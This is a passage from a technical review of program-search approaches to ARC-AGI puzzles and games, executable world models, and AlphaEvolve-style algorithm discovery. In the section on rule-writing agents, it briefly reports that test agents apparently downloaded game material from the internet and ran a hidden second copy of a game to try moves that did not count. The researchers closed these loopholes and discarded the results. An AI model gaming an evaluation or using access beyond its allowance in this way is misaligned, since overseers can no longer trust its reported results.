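The score is low by 2026 standards but more impressive than it looks. Case and Danger point out that the designers of ARC-AGI-2 removed every puzzle that a brute-force search could solve, so the puzzles AlexNot solved had all survived this filter. But they are too generous in describing 13.33% as on par with the top three private scores of 2025, because the public tasks are available during development. In 2020, Wind's DSL improved after Wind designed it around more of the public tasks, which shows how much a hand-built system can gain from them without cheating.

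A stronger result came from combining AlexNot with NVARC's published network. AlexNot processes all 240 hidden tasks in under five minutes, which leaves almost all 12 hours for the network, and the pair scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. This is evidence from hidden tasks that a fully symbolic solver can add something to direct prediction. The size of the contribution is less clear, because NVARC's 24.03% comes from the private set, so the difference of 7.5 points partly reflects different puzzles. A person can inspect the reasoning only for the answers that AlexNot supplies.

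*Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (Dyachenko, 2026) falls between these two extremes. A language model with four billion parameters proposes programs for each puzzle, and a genetic search then evolves them without further use of the model. In four prompts, the model describes the rule in words, chooses operations from a DSL of 41, sets their parameters, and writes complete programs. Each program has 20 slots, and each slot holds an operation and five arguments. Any combination of allowed values will run, so random changes can make a program wrong but can't stop it from running. The search keeps two separate populations of 4,000 programs each, with 40% of each population derived from the model's proposals, and scores each program by the fraction of output cells it gets right. It tests about 1.6 million programs in 200 generations.

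On the first 60 tasks of the public evaluation set, the language model's own programs solved two, and a genetic search seeded with the model's programs raised the total to six. Dyachenko also ran the search from random programs, and it solved nothing, not even puzzles that the combined system had solved. Some of these failed runs had high cell accuracy, including one that got 93.5% of the output cells right. In many puzzles, most of the output is background or an unchanged copy of the input, so a program can get nearly every cell right without implementing any part of the rule.

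The published settings suggest that the search did little except recombine existing material. Each slot has a 0.09% chance of mutating in each generation, and each of its six values then has a 0.5% chance of changing. Across both populations, this comes to

$$8{,}000 \times 20 \times 0.0009 \times 6 \times 0.005 \approx 4$$

changed values per generation, or fewer than 900 in the whole search. Nearly all the variation must therefore come from exchanging slots between programs. If the settings are as stated, the search mostly put together pieces that the language model or the initial random programs had already supplied, which would explain why the starting programs mattered so much.

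The experiment is small, and Dyachenko used 20 of its 60 puzzles during development. The settings of the random runs also changed along the way, so those runs are not a clean control. Three of the nine programs that reproduced all of a puzzle's demonstrations gave the wrong answer on the test input. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues found a similar proportion, although their system, which keeps using a language model during the search, solved far more puzzles (up to 57%).

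### ARC-AGI-2 scores by test set

The table groups the main ARC-AGI-2 results by test set. Scores in different groups are not directly comparable.

| System | Score | Cost per task | Readable program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Private set** | | | |
| Fields Model (2026) | 91.25% | Within contest limits | Method not reported |
| NVARC (2025) | 24.03% | $0.20 | No |
| **Semi-private set** | | | |
| Frieder's agents | 87.22% | About $0.20 (estimate) | Yes, but a refiner may alter the output |
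| Land's solver | 72.9% | $38.99 | Only for candidates written as code |
| Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $31 | Yes |
| AlexNot with NVARC | 31.53% | Within contest limits | Only for AlexNot's answers |
| Berman's system | 29.4% | $30 | English instructions |
| Pang's system | 26% | $4 | Yes |
| Trelis | 1.67% | Within contest limits | Yes |
| **Public evaluation set** | | | |
| Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues | Up to 57% | Not stated | Yes |
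| AlexNot alone | 13.33% | $0.000035 | Yes |
| Dyachenko's system | 10% (of 60 tasks) | Not stated | Yes |
| TRM | 8% | Not stated | No |

Readable programs appear at nearly every level of performance, so a system can use them and still score well on these puzzles. The proposer, which writes the programs, is the more important difference between systems. Every system in the table that writes programs and scores above 15% on its own uses a language model as the proposer. AlexNot, whose proposer is also readable, scores far lower. Its developers wrote the pattern-matchers by hand, which is the kind of built-in knowledge that Sutton warns about in his bitter lesson. A fair test of whether AlexNot could catch up would be to give it 100 or 10,000 times as much computation and see whether its score on hidden tasks kept rising. Even the larger amount would cost only 35 cents per puzzle.

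## Playing unfamiliar games by writing their rules as code

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of small video games without instructions, so the solver has to gather evidence by playing, whereas a grid puzzle provides all the evidence from the start. Many of the agents built for ARC-AGI-3 write each game's rules as a program, so the benchmark is a good way to study whether explicit programs help with open-ended tasks.

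### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation describes the format in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors, and can use some combination of five keys, an undo key and clicks on any cell. Nothing explains what the keys do or how to win, and the screen changes only when the player acts. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels require combining what the player has learned. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of the ten finished.

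There are 25 public games and two hidden sets of 55. The public games are deliberately easier than the hidden ones and share few mechanics with them. The foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human moves, to show that a program can get such a score without being able to work out an unfamiliar game.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If a fairly good first-time human player needed $h$ actions for a level and the agent needed $a$, the agent's score for that level is

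$$\min\left(\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,\ 1.15\right)$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a maximum score of 132%, but the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%.) Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the last level is worth 6/21 of the total, or 29%, and the first is worth 5%.

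Only actions in the game count toward the score. An agent can reason for hours, run code and simulate a million moves without losing a point, so it benefits from a world model in which to try out moves first.

### A small game and a program for it

In an invented game, much simpler than the real ones, two blocks, A and B, are in a corridor with a wall at each end, and the player has two keys, left and right.

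```
Level 1:   # A . . . B . #
Level 2:   # A . . B . . #
```

In level 1, the agent presses right. A moves one cell to the right and B moves one cell to the left. The agent presses right again, the blocks land on the same cell, and the level ends. The agent then writes the rule as a function from the current positions and a key to the next positions. It has not seen a block hit a wall, so it guesses that neither block moves if one of them is in the way of a wall:

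```
def step(a, b, key):
    d = 1 if key == "right" else -1
    if a + d in WALLS or b - d in WALLS:
        return a, b
    return a + d, b - d
```

The function reproduces both recorded moves. For level 2, the agent searches every position the function can reach, without making any moves in the game itself, and finds no way for the blocks to meet. A starts in column 1 and B in column 4, and under this rule their column numbers always add up to 5. The blocks can't share a cell because their column numbers would then have an even sum.

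So the agent is wrong about either the goal or the rule, and the guess about walls is an obvious thing to test. It presses left. A stays where it is, as predicted, but B moves right to column 5. The agent changes the function so that a wall stops only the block that hits it:

```
def step(a, b, key):
    d = 1 if key == "right" else -1
    if a + d not in WALLS: a = a + d
    if b - d not in WALLS: b = b - d
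    return a, b
```

The new function reproduces all three recorded moves. The columns now add up to 6, and the search finds that two moves right solve the level. The agent finishes level 2 in three actions, the fewest possible, even though one of them was an experiment.

In a real game with the code name m0r0, the player also controls two blocks, but in a maze. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that wrote transition functions for this game without being told to build a world model. When later levels introduced a switch, the agent added a variable for it. It then searched over pairs of block positions and found routes of more than 50 moves. Planning is often the easy part once the rules are right. With four possible moves at each step, there are $4^{50}$, or about $10^{30}$, sequences of 50 moves. But if the maze has 100 open cells, there are only 10,000 pairs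 of positions, or 20,000 with a switch that can be on or off, and the search needs to visit each of them only once.

### WorldCoder, PoE-World and OneLife

The method is older than ARC-AGI-3. In 2024 Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis presented WorldCoder, in which a language model writes a Python program for the rules of an environment and revises the program when its predictions don't match what the agent has seen. They tested it on grid worlds and simulated household tasks, where it needed far less interaction than deep reinforcement learning. WorldCoder also requires the program to be optimistic, meaning that some plan must lead to a reward under its rules. In the corridor game, this requirement would rule out the first function at the start of level 2, because no plan could win under it. The agent would then have a reason to question the wall rule before taking an action.

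WorldCoder writes a single program for the whole environment. This gets harder as the environment gets richer, since a correction to one rule can break another. PoE-World, which Wasu Piriyakulkij and colleagues presented in 2025, instead uses hundreds of small programs, each of which expresses one causal law. Program $i$ gives a probability $p_i$ to each possible next state, and the system combines them as

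$$p(\text{next state}) \propto \prod_i p_i(\text{next state})^{w_i}$$

where it learns the weights $w_i$ from observations. This is the same kind of multiplication that the ARChitects used to choose among candidate grids.

Suppose the player presses right while standing next to a wall. The law for that key gives a probability of 0.9 to moving right and 0.1 to staying. The law for walls gives 0.01 to moving and 0.99 to staying. If both laws have a weight of 1, the products are 0.009 for moving and 0.099 for staying, so the player stays with a probability of 92%. If the wall law has a weight of 2, this rises to 99.9%. PoE-World learned such laws for the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge from short demonstrations, and a planner could then use them in unseen levels.

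OneLife (Zaid Khan and colleagues, also 2025) gives each law a condition that determines when it applies. A law about zombies, for example, has no effect when there are none nearby. OneLife learns without rewards from a single unguided playthrough of a survival game with random events. It did better than a strong baseline in 16 of 23 scenarios.

A world model made of small laws partly addresses Wei Dai's worry about tangled programs, because a person can read one law at a time. But the law about the right key, read on its own, is false next to a wall. To predict what happens there, the reader has to know which other laws apply and how much weight each has. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have no random events, so agents can usually write one exact program without weights.

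### Agents built around rule-writing

Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, built one of the first such agents for ARC-AGI-3. A language model works in a folder with empty templates for the rules, the code that draws the screen, and the planner, and fills them in as it plays. A checking program replays every recorded action through the code and requires every cell of the predicted screen to match the actual one. Another program carries out a plan one move at a time and stops as soon as the game departs from the prediction. The agent also receives regular prompts to replace special cases with general rules, as a rough substitute for minimizing description length.

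With GPT-5.5, the agent finished 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12%. With the older GPT-5.4, it finished 8 and scored 41.29%. The results varied a lot, and on one game GPT-5.4 scored 100% and GPT-5.5 scored 57.8%. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes commits to a wrong world model too early and then keeps refining it. The replay check does little to prevent this, because a wrong model can pass it, as the first function for the corridor game did.

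Agents that can run code can also look for shortcuts. In an earlier version of the experiment, one agent apparently identified the game it was playing and downloaded material about it from the internet. Another appears to have started a second copy of the game, where it could try moves that didn't count. Rodionov closed these loopholes and discarded the affected results.

The best-known score for this approach comes from Schema, a harness released in July 2026. It has a language model decide which parts of the screen are objects, write the game's rules as a program, test the program against the game so far and use it to plan moves. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues report that, by their own measurement, Schema scored 98.98% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize has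 not verified either score.

Both scores benefit from second attempts. If a game scored below 80%, Zeng and colleagues ran it again with a stronger language model or a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. Rerunning low-scoring games this way would raise the average even if the model and setting stayed the same. An agent that scores 60% or 100% on a game with equal probability averages 80%, but it averages 90% if its developers rerun every 60% once and keep the better score.

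The gain over the same language model without a harness is still too large to explain this way. GPT-5.6 Sol alone scored 13.33% on the public games in ARC Prize's test. But the harness changes several things at once, including the agent's memory, tools and instructions, so the comparison doesn't show how much the rule program contributed. Other harnesses also did very well on the public set. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, in which the executable world model is optional. Tycho scored 100% by its developers' own measurement, at a cost of $2,986.

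### How much the program contributes

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four versions of one agent. The first had to keep a description of the rules in ordinary text. The second also had to maintain a program of the rules and a planner. The third added the prompts to simplify, and the fourth added fixed templates and the replay check. The table gives their scores on the 25 public games, with one run per game.

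| Language model and reasoning effort | Text | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring a program lowered the score in three of the four settings, by up to 7.7 points. The version with the replay check scored highest in every setting, although sometimes by a margin that could easily be chance. It used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens as the text version. The choice of language model and reasoning effort affected the score more than the choice of version did. Averaged over the four versions, the score rose from 34% in the top row to 73% in the bottom row.

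With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning effort, both versions finished all 183 levels. The text version scored 95.97% and the checked version scored 98.77%. The checked version took 7,758 actions, compared with 10,111 for the text version and 17,135 for the human reference players, but it used more than three times as many tokens as the text version. GPT-5.6 Sol came out after these games were public, and its training data may include them, so the results might not carry over to hidden games.

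All four versions could run Python at any time, so the result doesn't show that code is unnecessary. The text version could write a short script to check a guess or find a route, then discard it. Rodionov removed only the requirement to maintain a complete program. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) points out that nobody can run a rule written in prose against the recorded history, whereas a script whose output doesn't match the history shows that the agent's rule needs revision. The benefit seems to come more from such tests than from keeping the rules in a permanent file.

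Fox and colleagues provide more evidence for this. Their PRO-LONG system, which won first place in ARC Prize's 2026 paper competition, is an ordinary coding agent with very little added. After each action, the system appends the agent's plan, the action and the resulting screen to a log. It doesn't summarize or delete anything, and logs for a single game could exceed 320,000 lines. The agent can't read that much, so it searches the log with code.

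With GPT-5.5 and a limit of 500 actions per game, the log raised the score on the public games from 24.0% to 41.2%. Fox and colleagues then restricted the agent's tools. When it could only read files, it scored 23.1%, about the same as with all the tools but no log. Adding text search raised the score to 27.2%, and adding Python raised it to 38.3%. Letting the agent write and edit files added only 2.9 points more. In another test, after every call to the language model, they deleted everything the agent had saved except the log, and the score barely changed (40.7%). The agent needed a complete record and a way to compute with it, but could apparently rewrite its programs whenever it needed them.

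In one difficult level, the agent wrote a script that replayed every logged action through its own simulator and compared the predicted screens with the real ones. Rodionov and Schema had built this check into their harnesses, but here the agent came up with it unprompted. PRO-LONG nearly matched Schema at equal limits, with 82.1% against 84.4% for the better of two attempts, while using less than a quarter of the tokens. With 2,000 actions per game and Claude Fable 5, PRO-LONG scored 94.6% on single attempts and 97.4% with some games rerun.

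The log also helped in NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent and a single game can take more than 10,000 actions. Fox and colleagues had an agent with GPT-5.6 play the same dungeon five times in a row. The score estimates a human player's chance of winning after getting equally far. The best score averaged 24.5% when the agent kept its log between games and 13.5% without a log. This is useful evidence from outside ARC, but NetHack is famous, and the language model probably already knew its rules.

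Disposable programs make it harder for a person to see how the agent understood a game. A harness like Schema leaves one program with the rules in it, while an agent based on PRO-LONG leaves many scripts. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building such agents, reports 734 scripts for 25 games, about 29 per game. The reader has to work out which scripts the agent relied on and which were abandoned guesses. The complete log makes this possible because it shows what the agent had seen and planned at every step.

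### What worked in the contest

Entries to the ARC-AGI-3 contest must run offline, as in the grid-puzzle contest, so they can't use the language models from most of these experiments. The Duck, an entry by Tufa Labs, was in the lead at the end of June. It used an open language model with 27 billion parameters. According to ARC Prize, the Duck stores the state of the game in Python variables and plays from a live Python session, where it can inspect the screen, run a calculation, make a move and look at the result. It deletes its oldest messages to avoid filling the model's context window. The second- and third-place entries wrote no code. They showed a language model pictures of the screen and asked it for the next few actions in a fixed format.

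Tufa Labs found that the Duck did worse with hand-made tools and better when the language model could improvise. Most of the Duck's progress came from better language models and from letting the agent view the screen as both an image and text. These results fit Rodionov's finding that requiring a program can hinder an agent, and they are what Sutton's bitter lesson would predict about help that people design in advance.

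Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the contest in December with 72.56% on the fully hidden games. Its final entry may work differently from the June version. Frieder's agents, which are related to the grid-puzzle agents in the previous section, scored 75.56 on the live leaderboard after nine hours on one graphics card. They test guesses with short batches of actions and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. Their language model does not train on the test games, so everything they learn about a game is in these files or in the current conversation. A person could read the files to see which explanations an agent had considered and why it rejected them, which even a finished rule program would not show.

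Agents that write code can still score poorly. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an agent that can submit up to 100 moves to the game at once from inside Python, along with an optional function that predicts the result of each move. Combining code and play in one tool raised its score on hidden games only from 5.14% to 5.65%. According to the paper's subtitle, perception, not planning, governs ARC-AGI-3. If an agent mistakes part of the background for a movable block, even a perfect search through its world model will not help.

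### Language models without a rule-writing procedure

In its official test, ARC Prize gives language models no instructions for building a world model. At the launch in March 2026, it also gave them no tools and told them little more than to win the game and reply with an action. The best score on the semi-private games was then 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78%.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of Sol's difficulty to memory. The official harness kept the language model's reply for the next turn but not its private reasoning, so Sol could work out a rule and then lose it. OpenAI turned on two settings, one that retained the reasoning and one that compressed long conversations so the game could continue. Sol then finished all six levels of one public game in which no language model on the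 leaderboard had got past the first.

ARC Prize now reports results with two harnesses, defined in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the language model selects. The provider adapter also preserves the model's reasoning and compresses long conversations. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures come from Faisal.

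| Language model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Agents do not need a rule-writing procedure to play these games as efficiently as people, since GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score without one. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Its scores are also better evidence than Schema's because ARC Prize ran the model on hidden games.

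But ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic world models, wrote their mechanics as logical rules, and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. This resembles a DSL that the language model designs during a game. The difference from Schema is that ARC Prize describes no program running these rules. The language model apparently applied them itself, as in Berman's system for grid puzzles. This isn't completely certain, because a company could let its model use tools behind its own interface, where ARC Prize would not see them. For the December models, Faisal reports only scores, not whether they wrote rules or code while playing.

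So symbolic rules may be very useful for these games even if they don't need to be executable. Code seems to matter more when the language model is weaker or has a poor memory. The Duck's successor and Frieder's agents scored above 70 with open language models on contest hardware, in the same range as GPT-6.2 Astra using only notes. This comparison is rough because the test sets differ and the contest entries were built for ARC-AGI-3, while the official test tries to avoid such preparation. A better test would give the same language model the same hidden games with its reasoning retained, once with Python and once without. Scores would have little room to improve, but the two versions might differ in cost and in how often they acted on a wrong rule.

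With the standard harness, the language model's memory is entirely in notes that people can read, although a private shorthand may take some deciphering. The provider adapter also preserves what ARC Prize calls an "opaque reasoning state". The three language models with scores under both harnesses scored between 30 and 48 points higher with the adapter. The near-perfect scores therefore came from agents whose memory outsiders could not fully read, whereas anyone who has the file can read, edit and rerun a rule program like Schema's.

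## Searching for new algorithms and mathematical constructions

The designers of an ARC puzzle or game know its rules before any agent tries it. Program search can also tackle problems for which nobody knows the best answer, provided a computer can score each attempt. The usual method is evolutionary. A language model proposes changes to the best programs so far, an automatic test scores the results, and the high scorers become material for further proposals. (The evolved ARC solvers apply the same method to one puzzle at a time.)

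### One round of the search

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, presented FunSearch, the Google DeepMind system on which most later ones build. One of their experiments concerned bin packing. Items of various sizes arrive one at a time, and each has to go into a bin before the next one appears. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. The search works like this:

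1. A person writes a complete seed program and marks one function for the system to evolve. Here the fixed part of the program puts each item in the bin with the highest score, and the marked function calculates the scores. It starts out as "best fit", which prefers the bin that the item would fill most tightly.
2. FunSearch builds a prompt from two earlier versions of the function, with the better one second, and adds the first line of a third version.
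3. The language model writes the rest of the third version. This step is called mutation, after the random changes in older genetic programming.
4. The scorer runs the new program on a set of packing problems and counts the bins. FunSearch discards programs that crash, take too long or overfill a bin.
5. The new program joins a population, which consists of several "islands" that evolve separately. From time to time FunSearch clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a good program from one of the others.
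6. FunSearch selects programs for the next prompt, favoring high scores and short code.

FunSearch went through about a million proposals in this way. One of the functions it found works as follows:

```
for each bin with room for the item:
    gap   = space - item
    score = 1000 - space * gap
for the bin with the smallest gap:
    score = score * item - gap**4
```

Suppose an item of size 40 arrives, and two bins have 55 and 90 units of free space. Best fit would choose the first bin and leave a gap of 15. Items in this test range from 20 to 100, so nothing would ever fill that gap. Under the evolved function, the two bins score

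$$(1000 - 55 \times 15) \times 40 - 15^4 = -43{,}625 \quad \text{and} \quad 1000 - 90 \times 50 = -3{,}500$$

so the item goes into the second bin and leaves 50 units that a later item can use. If the tighter bin had 50 units free instead of 55, it would score 10,000 and get the item.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues read the code and found that several evolved functions share this strategy of filling a bin only if the fit is very tight. On the largest of four standard sets of problems, FunSearch's heuristic used 2.47% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 4.94% more for best fit. On 100,000 items from a distribution that resembles real scheduling problems, the excess was 0.03% for FunSearch's heuristic and 3.79% for best fit.

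The strategy can be stated briefly, but some details of the code are easy to miss. Multiplying by the item's size raises a positive score and lowers a negative one, so the same line of code can favor or penalize the tightest bin. The function's choice also depends on the unit of measurement. If someone recorded all the sizes in millimeters instead of centimeters, an item of 400 would go into the bin with 900 units free instead of the one with 500, although the packing problem would be the same. Best fit makes the same choice in any unit. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) examines the claim that FunSearch's programs tend to be interpretable, and cites research showing that FunSearch's bin-packing heuristics fail to generalize when the problem's parameters change.

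### A symmetry in the code

Reading the code was more clearly useful in pure mathematics. A cap set is a collection of vectors, each a list of digits from 0 to 2, in which no three different vectors add up to zero when multiples of 3 count as zero. In eight dimensions there are $3^8 = 6{,}561$ vectors, and the largest previously known cap set had 496. FunSearch evolved a function that gives each vector a priority. A fixed program then goes through the vectors from highest priority to lowest and keeps each one that doesn't break the rule. The best function produced a cap set of 512 vectors.

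This function has just over 30 lines and repeatedly checks whether a digit near the start of the vector equals the corresponding digit near the end. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used this pattern to describe the set by hand as four groups of 128 vectors, with explicit conditions for membership in each group.

A related problem is how fast the largest cap sets grow with dimension. Their size in $n$ dimensions is roughly $C^n$, and mathematicians knew only that $C$ was between 2.2180 and 2.756. FunSearch raised the lower bound to 2.2184 by finding a set of 792 vectors from which to build large cap sets. The researchers noticed that the program treated the twelve coordinates as four groups of three, and that the set stayed the same when the coordinates rotated within any group. They then restricted FunSearch to sets with this kind of symmetry, which made the search space much smaller, and reached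 2.2202. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore came after the researchers had read the code. The symmetry was also in the list of 792 vectors, but it was probably much easier to notice in a program of fewer than 25 lines.

### From functions to whole files

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to FunSearch that evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines, whereas FunSearch usually evolved 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve uses stronger language models, gives them more information about the problem and needs thousands of proposals instead of millions. Its scorer can run for hours and return several scores.

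Its best-known result concerns the multiplication of two 4×4 matrices. The schoolbook method needs 64 multiplications of individual numbers, and Volker Strassen's method from 1969 needs 49. AlphaEvolve found a procedure for matrices of complex numbers that needs 48. The saving grows when a computer applies the procedure repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix. For 256×256 matrices it does this four times, which takes

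$$\left(\frac{48}{49}\right)^4 \approx 0.92$$

times as many multiplications as Strassen's method.

AlphaEvolve found the 48-step procedure by evolving a program that searches for such procedures. That program is much harder to understand than its output. Over 15 successful edits, the language model added random noise that fades as the search proceeds, a penalty that pulls numbers toward whole or half values, and a limit that rises and falls in cycles. The number of adjustable settings grew from 2 to 13. A specialist can explain what each addition does, but the code doesn't show why this combination reaches 48 steps. Trusting the result doesn't require knowing this, because anyone can check the procedure by multiplying it out.

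Novikov and colleagues switched off AlphaEvolve's features one at a time to find out which ones mattered. On the matrix problem, results got significantly worse when every proposal started from the seed program instead of an evolved one, when the prompts left out background information, or when a small language model made all the proposals. Results also got worse when only one function could change, and when the language model could no longer improve its own instructions.

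AlphaEvolve was also tested on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. In 11 dimensions, for example, it found a way for 593 spheres to touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping, one more than the previous record.

In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) doubted that some of these results matter much. The 48-step procedure multiplies complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real numbers. Each complex multiplication takes three real multiplications, so the procedure needs between 50 and 144 real multiplications for real matrices, compared with 49 for Strassen's method. Davis also complained that the team had described only the 13 problems on which AlphaEvolve set a record, without saying what the others were or how much human effort went into each attempt.

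### A formula in Google's data centers

The shortest evolved program with a large measured benefit helps assign computing jobs to machines in Google's data centers. Let $c$ be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would take up, and $m$ the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

$$-\left(c + m + \frac{c}{m} + \frac{m}{c}\right)$$

and the job goes to a machine with a high score. If the job would take up 20% of both resources, the machine scores −2.4. If it would take up 20% of one and 80% of the other, the machine scores −5.25. The formula avoids such machines because they might run out of one resource while much of the other sits idle.

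Anyone can calculate this score by hand, so the program is simulatable in Lipton's sense. It also contains a small example of Wentworth's problem with labels, because the code calls the two shares "residuals", a word that normally means what is left over. But you can't tell from the formula why it beats its predecessor, because that depends on the mix of jobs Google runs. Novikov and colleagues showed that it does by testing it in a simulator and then measuring the whole fleet, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. They chose it over deep reinforcement learning, which would have produced a neural network, because it performed better and because code is easier to interpret, debug and predict. The formula can also do only limited damage, because it only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found able to run the job.

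AlphaEvolve made a matrix-multiplication routine for training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened the training by 1%. It also sped up a routine for the attention mechanism in language models by 32%, and human experts confirmed that this routine was correct for all possible inputs. It removed unnecessary bits from a chip's arithmetic circuit, but other design software independently found the same redundancy.

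### What mathematicians learned from the programs

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives a much fuller account of AlphaEvolve's successes and failures. The team, which included the mathematician Terence Tao, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems and reported on all of them. It matched the best known results in most cases and improved on several. How much the mathematicians learned from the code depended largely on what they had asked it to produce.

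In "search mode", each evolved program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far. A record may therefore come from a chain of programs, some making large improvements and others only small adjustments, so no single program explains it. Georgiev and colleagues say these programs are not easy to interpret. They could still study the objects the programs found, one of which inspired a separate paper by Tao.

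In "generalizer mode", a single program must construct a good object of any size, and its score depends on how well it does across many sizes. One such problem asks for the smallest set of points that contains a line in every direction, in a three-dimensional grid with $p$ points along each side that wraps around at the edges. For primes $p$ that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a construction with

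$$\frac{1}{4}p^3 + \frac{7}{8}p^2 - \frac{1}{8}$$

points. For $p = 13$, this comes to 697 of the 2,197 points in the grid. The improvement is small, since an earlier construction had the same first two terms. But the program was clear enough for Google's reasoning model Deep Think to derive the formula and a proof from it, and another system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that a computer could check. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

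For a similar problem about Nikodym sets, the program built complicated surfaces that even Deep Think had trouble analyzing. The mathematicians found the idea useful, but they replaced these surfaces with simpler ones and some random choices, and got a better construction than AlphaEvolve's.

Georgiev and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve produced more general and interpretable programs when they showed it solutions only for small sizes. This resembles the argument for short programs, because having fewer examples leaves less room for a program to handle each one separately. Expert advice also helped in one experiment with Nikodym sets, where AlphaEvolve at first found only sets somewhat larger than the best known ones. When the mathematicians told it what size was possible, but not how to reach it, it immediately found smaller sets and eventually came close to that size.

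Sometimes the code was hard to understand. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve worked overnight on a graph problem and found a program that did much better than anything the mathematicians had. The program was in Python, which they could presumably all read, but they didn't understand why it worked and had to "decompile" it into something with human meaning.

### New algorithms or better numbers

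A rising score doesn't show whether a search has found a new algorithm or only better numerical settings for an old one. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs of four AlphaEvolve-like systems on mathematical and programming tasks, with 100 steps per run. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings. Edits to a program's overall design were more likely to raise the score, but the language models made them less often. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same lineage.

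Pelleriti and colleagues then took programs from the middle of mathematical runs, kept their structure fixed and let a standard tuning method try 24 settings of their numbers. They compared the tuned program with the best program from the whole run in 15 cases, and it did at least as well in 13. So ordinary tuning could often have matched the gains from the later part of a run.

Over a typical mathematical run, the program became harder to read, growing a third longer while the count of numbers in it rose by 70%. Many of these numbers, like the 1000 in the bin-packing function, have no obvious meaning beyond having scored well. But the best program was typically only six edits away from the seed, so a reader could study those six changes and skip the rest of the run.

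The exact code is also partly due to chance. When Pelleriti and colleagues repeated the prompts behind 36 record-setting programs, the language model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically scored about three-quarters as high as the originals. Comparing several successful programs might reveal more about what a problem requires than studying one closely.

### Cheaper successors and new results

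Evolutionary search has become much cheaper and easier to use. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records for packing circles, at a total cost of $28. Its single Python script calls a language model once per step and keeps only the current best program instead of a population. In ablations, AlphaEvolve did much worse when it started from the initial program every time, so building on earlier results may matter more than how a system stores them.

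Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system has since improved lower bounds for Ramsey numbers and the traveling salesman problem, suggested quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones, and cut unnecessary data writes in Google's Spanner database by 20%. It also proposed a circuit for Google's next AI chips that Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, called counterintuitive yet efficient. Google can use such a circuit because engineers can verify it without finding it intuitive, but the example shows that a good design in a readable language can still be hard to understand.

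Google DeepMind has also begun to combine algorithm discovery with formal proof. In November, *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) described using teams of agents to improve quantum algorithms for modeling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes. Formal verification suits this kind of search because a scorer that measures only speed would give high scores to fast but incorrect algorithms.

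### Mathematics without a score to climb

FunSearch needs a score that rises gradually as programs improve. When Georgiev and colleagues looked for a way to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another, a score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better than a count of those that touched, because it also rewarded near misses. Romera-Paredes and colleagues considered proofs to be outside FunSearch's scope because a proof checker determines only whether a proof is valid, not how close an invalid proof is to being correct.

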